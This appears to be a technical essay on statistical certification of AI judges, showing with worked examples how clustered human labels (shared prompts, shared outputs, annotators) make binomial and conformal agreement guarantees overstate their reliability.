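# Hidden dependence in human-labeled calibration sets for AI judges

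## What a certificate of human agreement promises and assumes

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use AI judges because human verdicts are slow and expensive. A team that wants to know which of two chatbots answers better may have a million pairs of answers to compare, too many for people to read, so it has another model pick the better answer in each pair. AI judges' verdicts also feed public leaderboards and the reward signal that trains new models, so a judge's errors can have effects well beyond the original comparison.

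AI judges make errors. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had GPT-4 judge real user conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots, and its preference matched the human one 77.8% of the time. Some errors are systematic. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lists biases towards one position in the prompt, longer answers, and text that resembles the judge's own. Judges are also overconfident. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chat assistants, *Trust or Escalate* found an average gap of about 22 percentage points between the probability GPT-4-turbo gave its verdicts and the rate at which people agreed with them.

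One remedy is to let the judge abstain. Each verdict comes with a confidence score. The team uses the verdict if the score reaches a chosen level, the acceptance threshold, and otherwise sends the item to a person or drops it. The acceptance rate is the share of items whose verdicts are accepted (many papers call this coverage, which has a different meaning in conformal prediction, discussed below). The selective risk is the rate at which accepted verdicts disagree with humans. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

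A threshold of 0.9 won't give 90% agreement if the judge's confidence scores are inflated. The team therefore collects a calibration set, a batch of examples that people have labeled, runs the judge on it, and looks for a threshold above which the judge and people agree often enough. A statistical procedure then turns the comparison into a certificate, which states a rate of human agreement, called the certified agreement, as guaranteed for the verdicts the judge gives.

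In the example used throughout, a team has 500 accepted labels, from 100 prompts with 5 outputs each. The judge disagrees with the human label on 40 of them (8%). The team wants a selective risk of at most 10% and will tolerate a 10% chance that the procedure certifies a threshold whose risk exceeds that limit.

### From labels to a threshold

In the procedure of Jung and colleagues, the user first picks a risk tolerance α and a permitted failure probability δ (both 10% in the example). Each item is a query with two answers, and its human label is the preferred answer, decided by majority vote if several annotators judged it.

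For a candidate threshold λ, n(λ) is the number of calibration items on which the judge's confidence is at least λ. The empirical selective risk, R̂(λ), is the share of these items on which the judge and the human label differ. Choosing the loosest threshold with R̂(λ) below 10% is unreliable because R̂(λ) varies by chance between calibration sets. If the true selective risk is 11%, R̂(λ) will be 8% or 9% on some sets, and a team that draws one of those would certify a threshold that misses the target.

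The next step therefore replaces the observed rate with an upper bound on the true one:

$$\hat R^+(\lambda) = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n(\lambda), R) \le n(\lambda)\hat R(\lambda)) \ge \delta\}$$

Here Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n independent trials that each have probability R of producing one. The bound is the highest true rate R at which the probability of seeing as many disagreements as the team saw, or fewer, is still at least δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of a normal approximation. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) writes it in closed form as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and m − w, where w is the number of disagreements among m accepted labels.

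That works for a single threshold, but the team wants to try many, and each extra try is another chance for a threshold to pass by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tries, so each of a hundred candidate thresholds would have to pass at 0.1% instead of 10%. Jung and colleagues instead use fixed-sequence testing. They start at the strictest threshold (0.999, say), move step by step to looser ones, and stop at the last threshold before the upper bound rises above α.

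This requires no correction to δ. Call a threshold bad if its true selective risk exceeds α. To end on a bad threshold, the search has to get past the first bad one in the sequence. The chance of passing at that threshold is at most δ, however many bad thresholds come after it. The argument requires the order of testing to be fixed before anyone looks at the disagreements. Without a fixed order, searching over many thresholds can again raise the chance of ending on a bad one above δ. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* describes a judge that may search the web when unsure, with a second threshold for the second attempt, and the paper's search for thresholds runs over all pairs. Its proof covers any one pair chosen beforehand, and Badshah and colleagues separately report a Bonferroni version to account for the search over pairs.

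Even with no disagreements, the bound falls below 10% only once the judge has accepted 22 labels (0.9 to the 22nd power is 0.098). A sequence that starts at the strict end with fewer than 22 accepted labels therefore fails at its first step.

The resulting theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the selective risk at the chosen threshold is at most α. If a thousand teams each collected their own calibration set and followed the procedure with the example's settings, on average at least 900 would choose a threshold whose true selective risk is 10% or less.

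The theorem does not require good confidence scores, but better scores let the judge accept more items at the same guarantee. To improve the scores, Jung and colleagues developed Simulated Annotators, a method that shows the judge a few example judgments from each of several human annotators in turn and averages the resulting probabilities. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), a follow-up that trains a confidence estimator for this purpose, describes the framework as relying on the assumption that disagreement falls steadily as confidence rises. That seems too strong, since the argument about the first bad threshold does not use this assumption. A badly ordered score makes the search stop early, which lowers the acceptance rate.

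### The word "binomial"

Independence enters in half a sentence. Just before giving the bound, Jung and colleagues write that "the empirical risk is a binomial random variable" with n(λ) trials. (Strictly, the number of disagreements is binomial and the rate is that number divided by n(λ), which is how their appendix puts it.)

For the number of heads in n coin tosses to be a binomial count, every toss must have the same chance of heads and the tosses must be independent. Independence means that the probability of any combination of results is the product of the separate probabilities, so knowing how some tosses fell does not help to predict the others. In a calibration set, learning that the judge got label 17 wrong should not change the probability that it got label 18 wrong.

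*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* makes the same step more explicit. Badshah and colleagues assume that the calibration examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) and derive from this that the errors among the accepted verdicts are i.i.d. too, which justifies the Clopper–Pearson bound. Jung and colleagues also state the i.i.d. assumption, but only later in their paper, where they introduce an experiment on changed data.

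Now the running example, with all 500 labels treated as independent. If the true selective risk were exactly 10%, the expected number of disagreements would be 50, and the chance of seeing 40 or fewer would be about 7.5%. That is below the permitted 10%, so the procedure rules out a true risk of 10%. Lowering the hypothetical risk until the chance of 40 or fewer reaches 10% gives the upper bound: 9.8%. The certified agreement is therefore 90.2%, and the judge passes. (This takes for granted that the stricter thresholds in the sequence passed as well.)

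The certificate barely passes. With 41 disagreements instead of 40, the chance of seeing so few at a true risk of 10% would be 10.01%, and the certificate would fail. The number of labels matters as much as the number of errors. If the same 8% had come from 20 disagreements in 250 independent labels, the upper bound would have been 10.7%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether 500 rows in a spreadsheet are 500 independent draws.

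### Guarantees that hold on average

Most methods that do without the binomial distribution come from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that attach error guarantees to any predictive model without assuming anything about how the model works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction. This method uses one part of the data to build a score that measures how badly a proposed label fits an item. It then computes the score for the true label of each item in the other part, the calibration set, sorts these scores, and takes the one at a certain rank as a cutoff. For a new item, it returns every label whose score does not exceed the cutoff.

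With 500 calibration items and a 10% error level, the rank is 0.9 × 501 rounded up, which is 451. If the new item is no different in kind from the other 500, its score is equally likely to land at any of the 501 possible ranks, so the chance that it lands among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%. Ties can only raise this chance. The set therefore contains the true label with probability at least 90%. In conformal prediction, this probability is called coverage.

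Coverage differs from selective risk, which is the error rate on items where the judge returns a single label. A judge that compares two answers may return "A", "B", or "A or B", and the last always counts as correct but doesn't help anyone choose. Suppose the judge returns both labels on 60% of items and a single label on the other 40%, and a quarter of the single labels are wrong. Coverage is 60% plus 30%, or 90%, which exactly meets the target, but a person who acts on the single labels will be wrong 25% of the time.

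SCOPE targets the selective risk directly. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as its uncertainty score, so a judge that simply favors the first position gets a high score. To set the threshold, Badshah and colleagues keep a running total, adding −α for every accepted verdict that agrees with the human label and 1 − α for every accepted verdict that disagrees. They choose the loosest threshold at which the total is at most −1. This leaves room for a single new item, which can add at most 1 − α, which is less than 1. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) developed the rule for question answering in *LEC*.

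In the running example the total is 40 × 0.9 − 460 × 0.1 = −10, and the judge passes comfortably. With 500 accepted labels, the total is the number of disagreements minus 50, so SCOPE would pass a judge with up to 49 disagreements, while the procedure of Jung and colleagues stops at 40.

The gap between 40 and 49 comes from the different guarantees the two methods give. SCOPE's guarantee is marginal, which means it holds on average over possible calibration sets. Some of the thousand teams will have a selective risk above 10% and others below it, but their pooled errors will be at most 10% of their pooled verdicts. The guarantee does not limit how many teams exceed 10%. At 49 disagreements in 500 independent labels, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 11.7%, so the team could not rule out a true risk well above its target.

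Wang and colleagues call the methods built on upper bounds "often overly conservative" and report that their own rule accepts more correct answers. It does, but at least part of the gain comes from offering a weaker, marginal guarantee. That may be enough for a research group that averages over many benchmarks, but a company that calibrates its judge once and then runs it for a year would presumably want a guarantee about the one calibration set it has.

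The SCOPE guarantee is also doubtful even if its assumptions hold. Its proof uses exchangeability to replace the expected loss on the new item with the expected average loss over the calibration items and the new item together, all at the same threshold. But the threshold is chosen using only the calibration items, so the new item can't be treated as interchangeable with them. A standard argument closes this gap for losses that never rise as the threshold tightens, but the selective loss can rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that for a closely related rule, one without the −1, the selective risk is at most α plus 2·max(α, 1 − α)·E[K]/(n + 1). Here n is the number of calibration items, and K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one item is removed. With 500 items and α at 10%, each unit of E[K] adds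 0.36 percentage points to the bound. Angelopoulos expects K to be small when the confidence score ranks errors sensibly, so the effect is probably slight in practice, but a stated limit of 10% should be read as approximate.

### Exchangeable labels need not be independent

The conformal methods assume exchangeability, which is weaker than assuming i.i.d. data. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. I.i.d. labels are always exchangeable, but exchangeable labels can be dependent, as an example with two labels shows.

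Suppose half of all prompts are easy, and the judge never disagrees with people on them. The other half are hard, and on those it disagrees 20% of the time. If we pick a prompt at random and collect two outputs for it, each label has a 10% chance of being a disagreement. The two labels are exchangeable, because nothing distinguishes the first output from the second, but they are not independent. Both are disagreements with probability ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%, while independent labels would give 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. A disagreement on the first output shows that the prompt is hard, which raises the chance of a disagreement on the second from 10% to 20%.

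*A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains that averaging two or more distributions under which the variables are independent usually produces a distribution under which they are exchangeable but no longer independent. Here the two distributions are those for easy and hard prompts. Exchangeable variables can also tend to differ from each other. In a two-variable example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, while (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8.

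The number of disagreements then no longer follows a binomial distribution. For the two outputs above, the probabilities of zero, one and two disagreements are 82%, 16% and 2%. A binomial count with the same 10% rate has probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%. The average is the same, but the shared prompt makes zero or two disagreements more likely and exactly one less likely. The difference hardly matters for two labels, but it adds up over a whole calibration set. The Clopper–Pearson bound cannot account for it, because its only inputs are the number of labels, the number of disagreements and δ.

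SCOPE and split conformal prediction assume only exchangeability, but their proofs need it to hold for the full list of labels, including the new item's. The running example has 100 prompts with 5 outputs each. Outputs for the same prompt are exchangeable with each other, but the next item the judge evaluates will usually come from a new prompt. Labels 1 and 2 then share a prompt, while label 1 and the new label do not. Swapping label 2 with the new label therefore changes the joint distribution, so the full list is not exchangeable.

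### Four kinds of dependence

Labels in a calibration set can depend on each other in four common ways. Several outputs may answer the same prompt, so a judge that misreads the prompt will disagree with several labels at once. One annotator may label many items, and an annotator with unusual tastes will repeatedly disagree with the judge. Labels may arrive in time order, so those collected around the same time share conditions such as the annotation guidelines or the mix of users. And prompts may repeat, exactly or nearly, in rows that look unrelated. A group of labels that share a source of variation, such as a prompt or an annotator, is called a cluster.

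Dependence can make a certificate unreliable even if the data do not change after calibration. When the data do change, because the judge meets new chatbots or new topics, statisticians call it distribution shift. The calibration result was right when it was computed, but the judge's selective risk has since changed. With dependence, next week's items can come from exactly the same population as the calibration set, and the disagreement rate measured at a given threshold is still correct on average. But when clustered labels tend to err together, the rates measured on individual calibration sets vary more widely around the true risk than the binomial distribution allows, so more than the permitted 10% of sets can pass when they should not. A team that monitors its incoming data for drift will not detect this problem.

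Jung and colleagues tested their procedure under distribution shift by splitting the Chatbot Arena data into two parts with no chatbot in common, then calibrating on one and testing on the other. The procedure still met the target in more than 90% of runs. However, the bound used in this experiment assumed that every calibration label was an independent draw.

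## How dependence inflates certified agreement

The Clopper–Pearson bound ignores clustering, so it is the same whether 40 disagreements are spread over 40 prompts or concentrated in 8. The observed disagreement rate is less reliable in the second case, so the bound is too close to it. The threshold search then goes on to accept looser thresholds that it should have rejected.

### How strongly disagreements cluster

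The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between judge-human disagreement on one label and on another in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, a disagreement on one label does not change the chance of a disagreement on the other. If ρ is 1, the judge agrees with the human labels on either all of a cluster or none of it. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines the same quantity as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance.

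The easy and hard prompts described earlier show how the two definitions are related. The judge disagrees with people 0% of the time on the easy half of the prompts and 20% of the time on the hard half, so the variance of the disagreement rate between prompts is 0.01. A single label has a 10% chance of disagreement overall, so its variance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Dividing the between-prompt variance by the single-label variance gives a ρ of about 0.11.

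The running example assumes ρ = 0.3. If the true selective risk is 10%, a disagreement on one output raises the chance of disagreement on another output for the same prompt from 10% to 37%.

A correlation of 0.3 is high by the standards of some fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20, though with a very wide range. Language model data can be more strongly clustered. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a clustered standard error 1.88 times the ordinary one for MGSM, a benchmark that poses each school mathematics question in several languages. With ten versions of each question, that implies a ρ of about 0.28. Repeated ratings of one item by the same AI judge are even more alike. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93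 on the VerifyBench benchmark, so ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Five different outputs for one prompt are presumably less alike than ten ratings of one output, so 0.3 seems reasonable. Each team would still have to estimate its own value.

### The design effect

Suppose the judge accepts n labels in b independent clusters of m labels each, and the true selective risk is R. Count each disagreement as 1 and each agreement as 0. A single label then has variance R(1 − R). The variance of the number of disagreements in one cluster is the sum of m such variances plus the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different labels, each of which is ρR(1 − R). The total for a cluster is mR(1 − R)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Variances add across independent clusters, and dividing by n² turns the count into a rate:

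$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{R(1-R)}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The fraction is the variance under the binomial distribution. The factor in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would give the same precision.

In the running example, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 500 labels carry about as much information as 227 independent ones. With 8% disagreement on 227 independent labels, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the judge's disagreement with people would be about 10.8%. This lowers the certified agreement from 90.2% to 89.2%, which is no longer enough to pass.

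This calculation is a shortcut. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the Clopper–Pearson interval applies to a whole number of independent trials, while the effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance. Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly, for instance with a beta-binomial distribution, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also uses for clustered test questions. In this model, each cluster gets its own error rate from a beta distribution, and its labels are then independent draws at that rate. With a true selective risk of 10% and a ρ of 0.3, the chance of 40 or fewer disagreements is about 17%, compared with 7.5% in the binomial calculation. Since 17% is above the permitted 10%, the team can't rule out a true risk of 10%, and the certificate fails on this calculation too.

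The certificate would fail with a much smaller correlation. It passed by a margin of one disagreement, and a ρ of about 0.06 is enough to raise the chance of 40 or fewer disagreements above 10%.

### How often a 10% bound fails

Under a normal approximation, a bound with a nominal 10% failure rate sits about 1.28 standard errors above the observed rate, because a normal variable falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below its mean 10% of the time. With a design effect of 2.2, the true standard error is √2.2, or about 1.48, times the one in the formula. The margin is then only 0.86 true standard errors, so the bound fails about 19% of the time instead of 10%.

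For clusters of five labels, the same calculation gives:

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective labels out of 500 | True failure probability of a nominal 10% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 500 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 357 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 227 | 19% |
| 0.6 | 3.4 | 147 | 24% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 100 | 28% |

These figures apply to the worst case, a threshold whose true risk is just above the target. The exact figure in the running example is 17%, because the number of disagreements must be a whole number and the test is slightly stricter than its nominal level. The fixed-sequence search of Jung and colleagues does not fix this, because it relies on the bound holding at the first bad threshold. If that threshold passes with probability 19%, as many as 190 of a thousand teams could end up with a judge that misses its target, whereas the theorem guarantees no more than 100 on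 average.

Other fields have the same problem. In the simulations of *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, analyses that ignored differences between clusters found nonexistent effects in about 20% to 50% of runs, depending on cluster size and how much the clusters differed. Most papers on AI judges still assume there is no such dependence. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* notes that existing calibration methods typically assume independent samples, and then restates the binomial count.

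Collecting more outputs for the same prompts raises the effective sample size only toward a limit, the number of prompts divided by ρ. With 100 prompts and a ρ of 0.3, that limit is 333 labels. At an observed rate of 8%, the certificate would narrowly fail even with unlimited outputs per prompt.

### Only the accepted labels count

Both m and ρ refer to the labels the judge accepts at a given threshold, so the design effect changes during the search. At a strict threshold, the judge may accept only one output for most prompts, so clustering hardly matters. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1.3 when the judge accepts two outputs for every prompt and 2.2 when it accepts all five. If ρ stays roughly constant, the binomial bound is therefore most misleading at loose thresholds, where the search is likely to stop.

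ρ may not stay exactly constant, though, because the disagreements that remain at a strict threshold are the judge's confident mistakes, which may cluster more or less than its hesitant ones. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, measured a similar change in conformal prediction, where the relevant correlation is between two scores falling on the same side of the cutoff. In news text scored with a model that finds names, about 1,000 sentences drawn as whole documents were equivalent to 217 independent sentences for a cutoff at the median and 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. A team therefore cannot compute a calibration set's effective sample size once and reuse it at every threshold.

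Abstention also makes clusters unequal, since the judge may accept all the outputs for one prompt and only one for the next. Large clusters have a disproportionate effect because they contain more pairs of labels. If every cluster has the same ρ, the formula still works with m replaced by the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. Suppose 50 prompts have nine accepted labels each and another 50 have one each. The average is still five, but the corrected m is 8.2, the design effect is 3.2, and the 500 labels are equivalent to only 158 independent ones. In one of Noonan's simulations, with cluster sizes from 1 to 16, using the plain average understated the standard deviation by 29%.

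### Tiny correlations in very large clusters

In the design effect, ρ is multiplied by m − 1, so even a very small correlation can substantially increase standard errors when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that a ρ of 0.01 increases standard errors by a factor of 1.04 in clusters of 10, 1.41 in clusters of 100 and 3.31 in clusters of 1,000.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found correlations of this size on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects, or about 859 per subject. Kotawala measured how strongly the difference in scores between neighbouring models in the top ten clustered by subject. The median correlation over the nine pairs was only 0.0010, but it gives a design effect of 1.88, which reduces the 12,032 questions to about 6,400 effective ones.

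For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was 0.036 and the design effect was 31.5. Under independence, 432 questions would have been enough to reliably detect the gap between these two models. With the correction, the number rises to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains. Of all nine pairs, the benchmark could not reliably separate four before the correction and six after it.

With only 14 clusters, these estimates are rough, and they depend on the choice of cluster. The count went back to four when Kotawala grouped the questions at random, and rose to nine when the groups were four difficulty levels. The correction also treats the 14 subjects as a sample from a larger population. Someone who cares only about these 14, in these proportions, has no sampling error from the choice of subjects and should not apply it.

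A calibration set can have the same structure. Suppose the 500 labels came from five topics, with 100 labels each, and the judge will be used on other topics. A ρ of 0.0025 would raise the design effect to about 1.25, roughly the level at which the running certificate fails. The normal approximation is also unreliable with so few clusters, so the true situation could be worse.

### The average barely moves

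The guarantees so far have been high-probability ones. Conformal prediction usually offers a marginal guarantee instead, and an exact result for it shows how differently clustering affects the two kinds of guarantee.

The coverage of a split conformal cutoff is the share of new items whose true label scores at or below it, and it varies from one calibration set to another. If the n calibration scores are independent and continuous and the cutoff is the k-th smallest, the coverage follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. This is because replacing each score with the share of the population below it gives independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage is the k-th smallest of these, which is a standard example of a beta distribution. For 500 scores and a 90% target, k is 451 and the distribution is Beta(451, 50).

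Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, analyzed the opposite extreme, where all m scores in a cluster are identical. If each of 100 prompts has five identical scores, position 451 in the sorted list falls in the 91st group of five, so the cutoff is the 91st smallest of 100 independent values. The coverage therefore has a Beta(91, 10) distribution, exactly as if the team had collected 100 labels.

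| | Independent scores, Beta(451, 50) | Identical scores within prompts, Beta(91, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean coverage | 90.0% | 90.1% |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Chance that coverage is below 88% | 7% | 23% |
| Chance that coverage is below 85% | under 0.1% | 5.5% |

Mean coverage rises slightly because the rank is rounded up to the next whole cluster, but the spread more than doubles. About one team in eighteen gets coverage below 85%, which almost never happens with independent scores.

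Real clusters lie between these extremes. Noonan proved that when there are many clusters, the variance of the coverage is p(1 − p)/n times the design effect, where p is the target coverage and the design effect uses the correlation at the cutoff. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 would give a standard deviation of 2.0 points. The mean coverage can also rise or fall, by an amount that the correlation alone does not determine. This shift is inversely proportional to the number of clusters, so it shrinks faster than the standard deviation, which is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. In one of Noonan's calculations, with 50 clusters of four strongly correlated scores, the mean coverage fell by 0.34 percentage points. The standard deviation in a very similar simulation was about ten times as large.

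This kind of clustering therefore does little harm to a marginal guarantee, even though the exchangeability assumed in its proof no longer holds. The same is probably true of SCOPE. Its rule is not a simple quantile cutoff, so the beta distributions don't apply to it directly. But its guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and equal-sized clusters don't change the expected disagreement rate at any fixed threshold. A company that calibrates only once still gets a single draw from the wider distribution.

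### When cluster size is related to difficulty

The problems above affect precision, since the observed rate is right on average but varies more than the bound allows for. Pooling clustered labels can also bias the rate, making it wrong on average, when the number of labels in a cluster is related to how often the judge errs there. This is because pooling weights each cluster by its size.

Suppose a team generates eight outputs for each of 100 prompts and the judge accepts all 800 verdicts. Annotators skip outputs they find difficult to assess, so the 50 easy prompts keep all eight labels each and the 50 hard prompts keep only two. That leaves 400 labels from easy prompts and 100 from hard ones. The judge disagrees with people on 4% of the easy-prompt labels (16) and 24% of the hard-prompt labels (24), for a total of 40 disagreements in 500 labels. The pooled rate is 8%, as in the running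 example, so the binomial certificate for agreement is again 90.2%.

After deployment, nobody skips the hard outputs. If the skipped outputs resemble the labeled ones from the same prompts, the true selective risk is 14%, halfway between 4% and 24%. Sampling ten times as many prompts would not correct the error. The pooled rate would only vary less around 8%, which would raise the certificate's confidence without making it more accurate.

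Statisticians call this informative cluster size. Nevalainen, Datta and Oja (2018), in *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size*, call the size noninformative if the distribution of an outcome is the same whatever the size of its cluster, and informative otherwise. One of their examples comes from dentistry. People with poor dental health tend to have fewer teeth left, so a study that pools teeth gives too much weight to healthy mouths. (*Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* notes that definitions in the literature differ in detail. Some compare average outcomes across cluster sizes, while others ask whether the cluster's own random effect is independent of its size.)

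Weighting each label by the inverse of its cluster's size removes the bias. This is equivalent to computing a rate for each prompt and averaging the rates, which in the example gives (4% + 24%)/2, the correct 14%. Taking one label per cluster also removes the bias but wastes data. In a simulated case, Nevalainen and colleagues found a variance of 0.100 for one observation per cluster and about 0.057 for the average of cluster means.

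The effect can be large in data from language models. Noonan examined 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions. Each question had between 8 and 135 partial solutions, and the number fell as the average score rose. Weighting every question equally, instead of every partial solution, lowered the coverage of the same cutoff from 89.1% to 84.1%. Noonan used a stand-in for the original system's score, so neither figure measures that system's performance. Still, a five-point change from weighting alone would decide whether most certificates are granted.

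Weighting prompts equally is not always right, however. Suppose the annotators label everything and clusters differ in size only because the judge abstains more often on hard prompts. It will abstain in the same way after deployment, so hard prompts will also supply fewer of the accepted verdicts then. The pooled rate therefore estimates the selective risk correctly, and equal weights would overstate it. The right weighting depends on why the sizes differ and whether the same cause will operate in use.

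A reported rate also needs a stated unit. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The company sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Four in 328 is a rate per prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of responses, out of 1,640, that were judged more harmful than the refusal.

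### If the correlation is zero or negative

If ρ is zero, the design effect is 1 and the binomial variance is correct. If ρ is negative, the design effect is below 1 and the usual bound is too cautious. For example, *Prevention of Malaria in Pregnancy with Intermittent Preventive Treatment*, a survey of clinics in Mali, reports a correlation of −0.007 and a design effect of 0.58 for whether staff told women to return in four to five weeks.

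This is correct as a point about variance, and a team with good evidence of zero correlation has little reason to worry about losing precision. But negative correlation is unlikely in a calibration set. If clusters matter because some prompts are harder than others, ρ is a ratio of variances and cannot be negative. For ρ to be negative, a disagreement on one output has to make disagreements on other outputs for the same prompt less likely, as might happen if the judge had to pick exactly one winner among the five. The possible gain is also limited. At a true risk of 10% with five labels per prompt, ρ reaches its minimum of −0.11 when no prompt has more than one disagreement, which gives a design effect of 0.56. Positive correlation can raise the design effect to 5.

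A low estimate of ρ is weak evidence of independence. With 100 prompts and five labels each, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.03 even when the labels are independent. A true correlation of 0.06, enough to overturn the certificate in the running example, could still produce an estimate near zero. Kotawala sets slightly negative estimates to zero before computing the design effect, which at least keeps noise from raising the effective sample size above the number of labels.

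Teams can also measure the wrong correlation. They need to know whether disagreements cluster, which may happen even when the judge's confidence scores show no clustering. Noonan scored 11,873 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with several questions per paragraph. The scores had an estimated correlation of −0.0026 within paragraphs. When Noonan recorded only whether each score fell above or below the 90th percentile, the estimate was 0.064. The Malian survey also shows how much the correlation depends on the outcome measured. At the same level of clinic, whether women took the preventive drug under observation had a correlation of 0.353 and a design effect of 21.

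A true correlation of zero does not remove bias. In the example with skipped outputs, suppose each easy output independently has a 4% chance of a disagreement and each hard output a 24% chance. Then ρ is zero among the easy prompts and among the hard prompts. If the team repeated the exercise with the same mix of cluster sizes, the pooled rate would vary slightly less than the binomial distribution predicts, but it would still be centred on 8%, six points below the true risk.

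## Labels that share a prompt: several outputs and repeated prompts

Collecting several outputs for each prompt saves money, because an annotator who has already read a long article or worked through a maths problem needs little extra time to assess a second output. But if the judge disagrees with people about the first output, it may well disagree about the second for the same reason.

Some prompts produce answers that are hard to tell apart. If five chatbots all answer a simple factual question correctly, human preferences between any two answers will be nearly random, and even a very good judge will disagree with about half of those labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, compared with about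 80% on the easiest.

The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, which suggests that many of the disagreements came from different readings of the task. A judge can also read an ambiguous prompt differently from the annotators. "Make this shorter" can mean trimming a paragraph lightly or reducing it to a single sentence. If the judge assumes the first and the annotators assume the second, the judge will pick the wrong answer in most pairs where the lengths differ.

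The judge may also lack the knowledge to assess any answer to a prompt. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with answers from two weaker models, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 trials, but in 3 when it also had a reference solution. Without a reference solution, a judge may pass every output that contains the same plausible mistake.

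When asked separately, GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it had misjudged, so ignorance was not the whole explanation. The answers it was reading had misled it. Errors like that depend on the particular output as well as the prompt, as does missing one invented citation in an otherwise good answer. This is why the correlation within a prompt is usually well below 1.

### Comparisons that share an output

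Pairwise comparisons for the same prompt can also share an answer, so overrating one answer can cause several errors. Suppose six chatbots answer a prompt and people would rank the answers from A (best) to F (worst). The judge produces the same ranking except that it puts D first, because D is the longest. It then disagrees with people on D against A, B and C, but agrees on the other 12 pairs.

Judges make this kind of mistake. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each one with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

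Six outputs make 15 pairs, and each pair shares an output with 8 of the other 14. If ρ₁ is the correlation between disagreements on two pairs that share an output, and ρ₀ is the correlation for two pairs that share only the prompt, the design effect is 1 + 8ρ₁ + 6ρ₀. If ρ₁ is 0.4 and ρ₀ is 0.2, the design effect is 5.4, so the 15 comparisons are worth about 2.8 independent ones. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 in both cases would give a design effect of only 3.8.

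An output normally belongs to one prompt, so grouping the labels by prompt captures both kinds of link. The main exception is stock text, such as a standard refusal, which can appear word for word under many prompts.

Shared outputs are common in the data of Stiennon and colleagues. They trained a series of reward models, which learn to predict human preferences, and listed which summaries people had compared for each. For the third model, 23,689 of the 47,145 comparisons included the original poster's summary. A post has only one such summary, so any two of these comparisons for the same post share it.

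### How few prompts the standard sets contain

*SummEval* (2020) is a popular source of human ratings for testing AI judges. It contains 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary, producing 12,800 annotations. Each annotation scores four qualities, including coherence and fluency, so counting every score separately gives 51,200 data points from 100 articles.

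Researchers often use only a subset of these summaries. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) tested judges on 700 of them, seven for each of 100 articles. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024) built SummEval-OP, a similar set for summaries of product reviews. Its ratings are even more concentrated. Three raters scored 13 summaries per product on seven qualities, so the 8,736 ratings cover only 32 products.

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions in MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories. They collected about 3,000 expert votes on the answers of six models, or about 38 votes per question. In Chatbot Arena, which the same paper introduced, users write their own prompts, so labels share a prompt mainly when people type the same thing.

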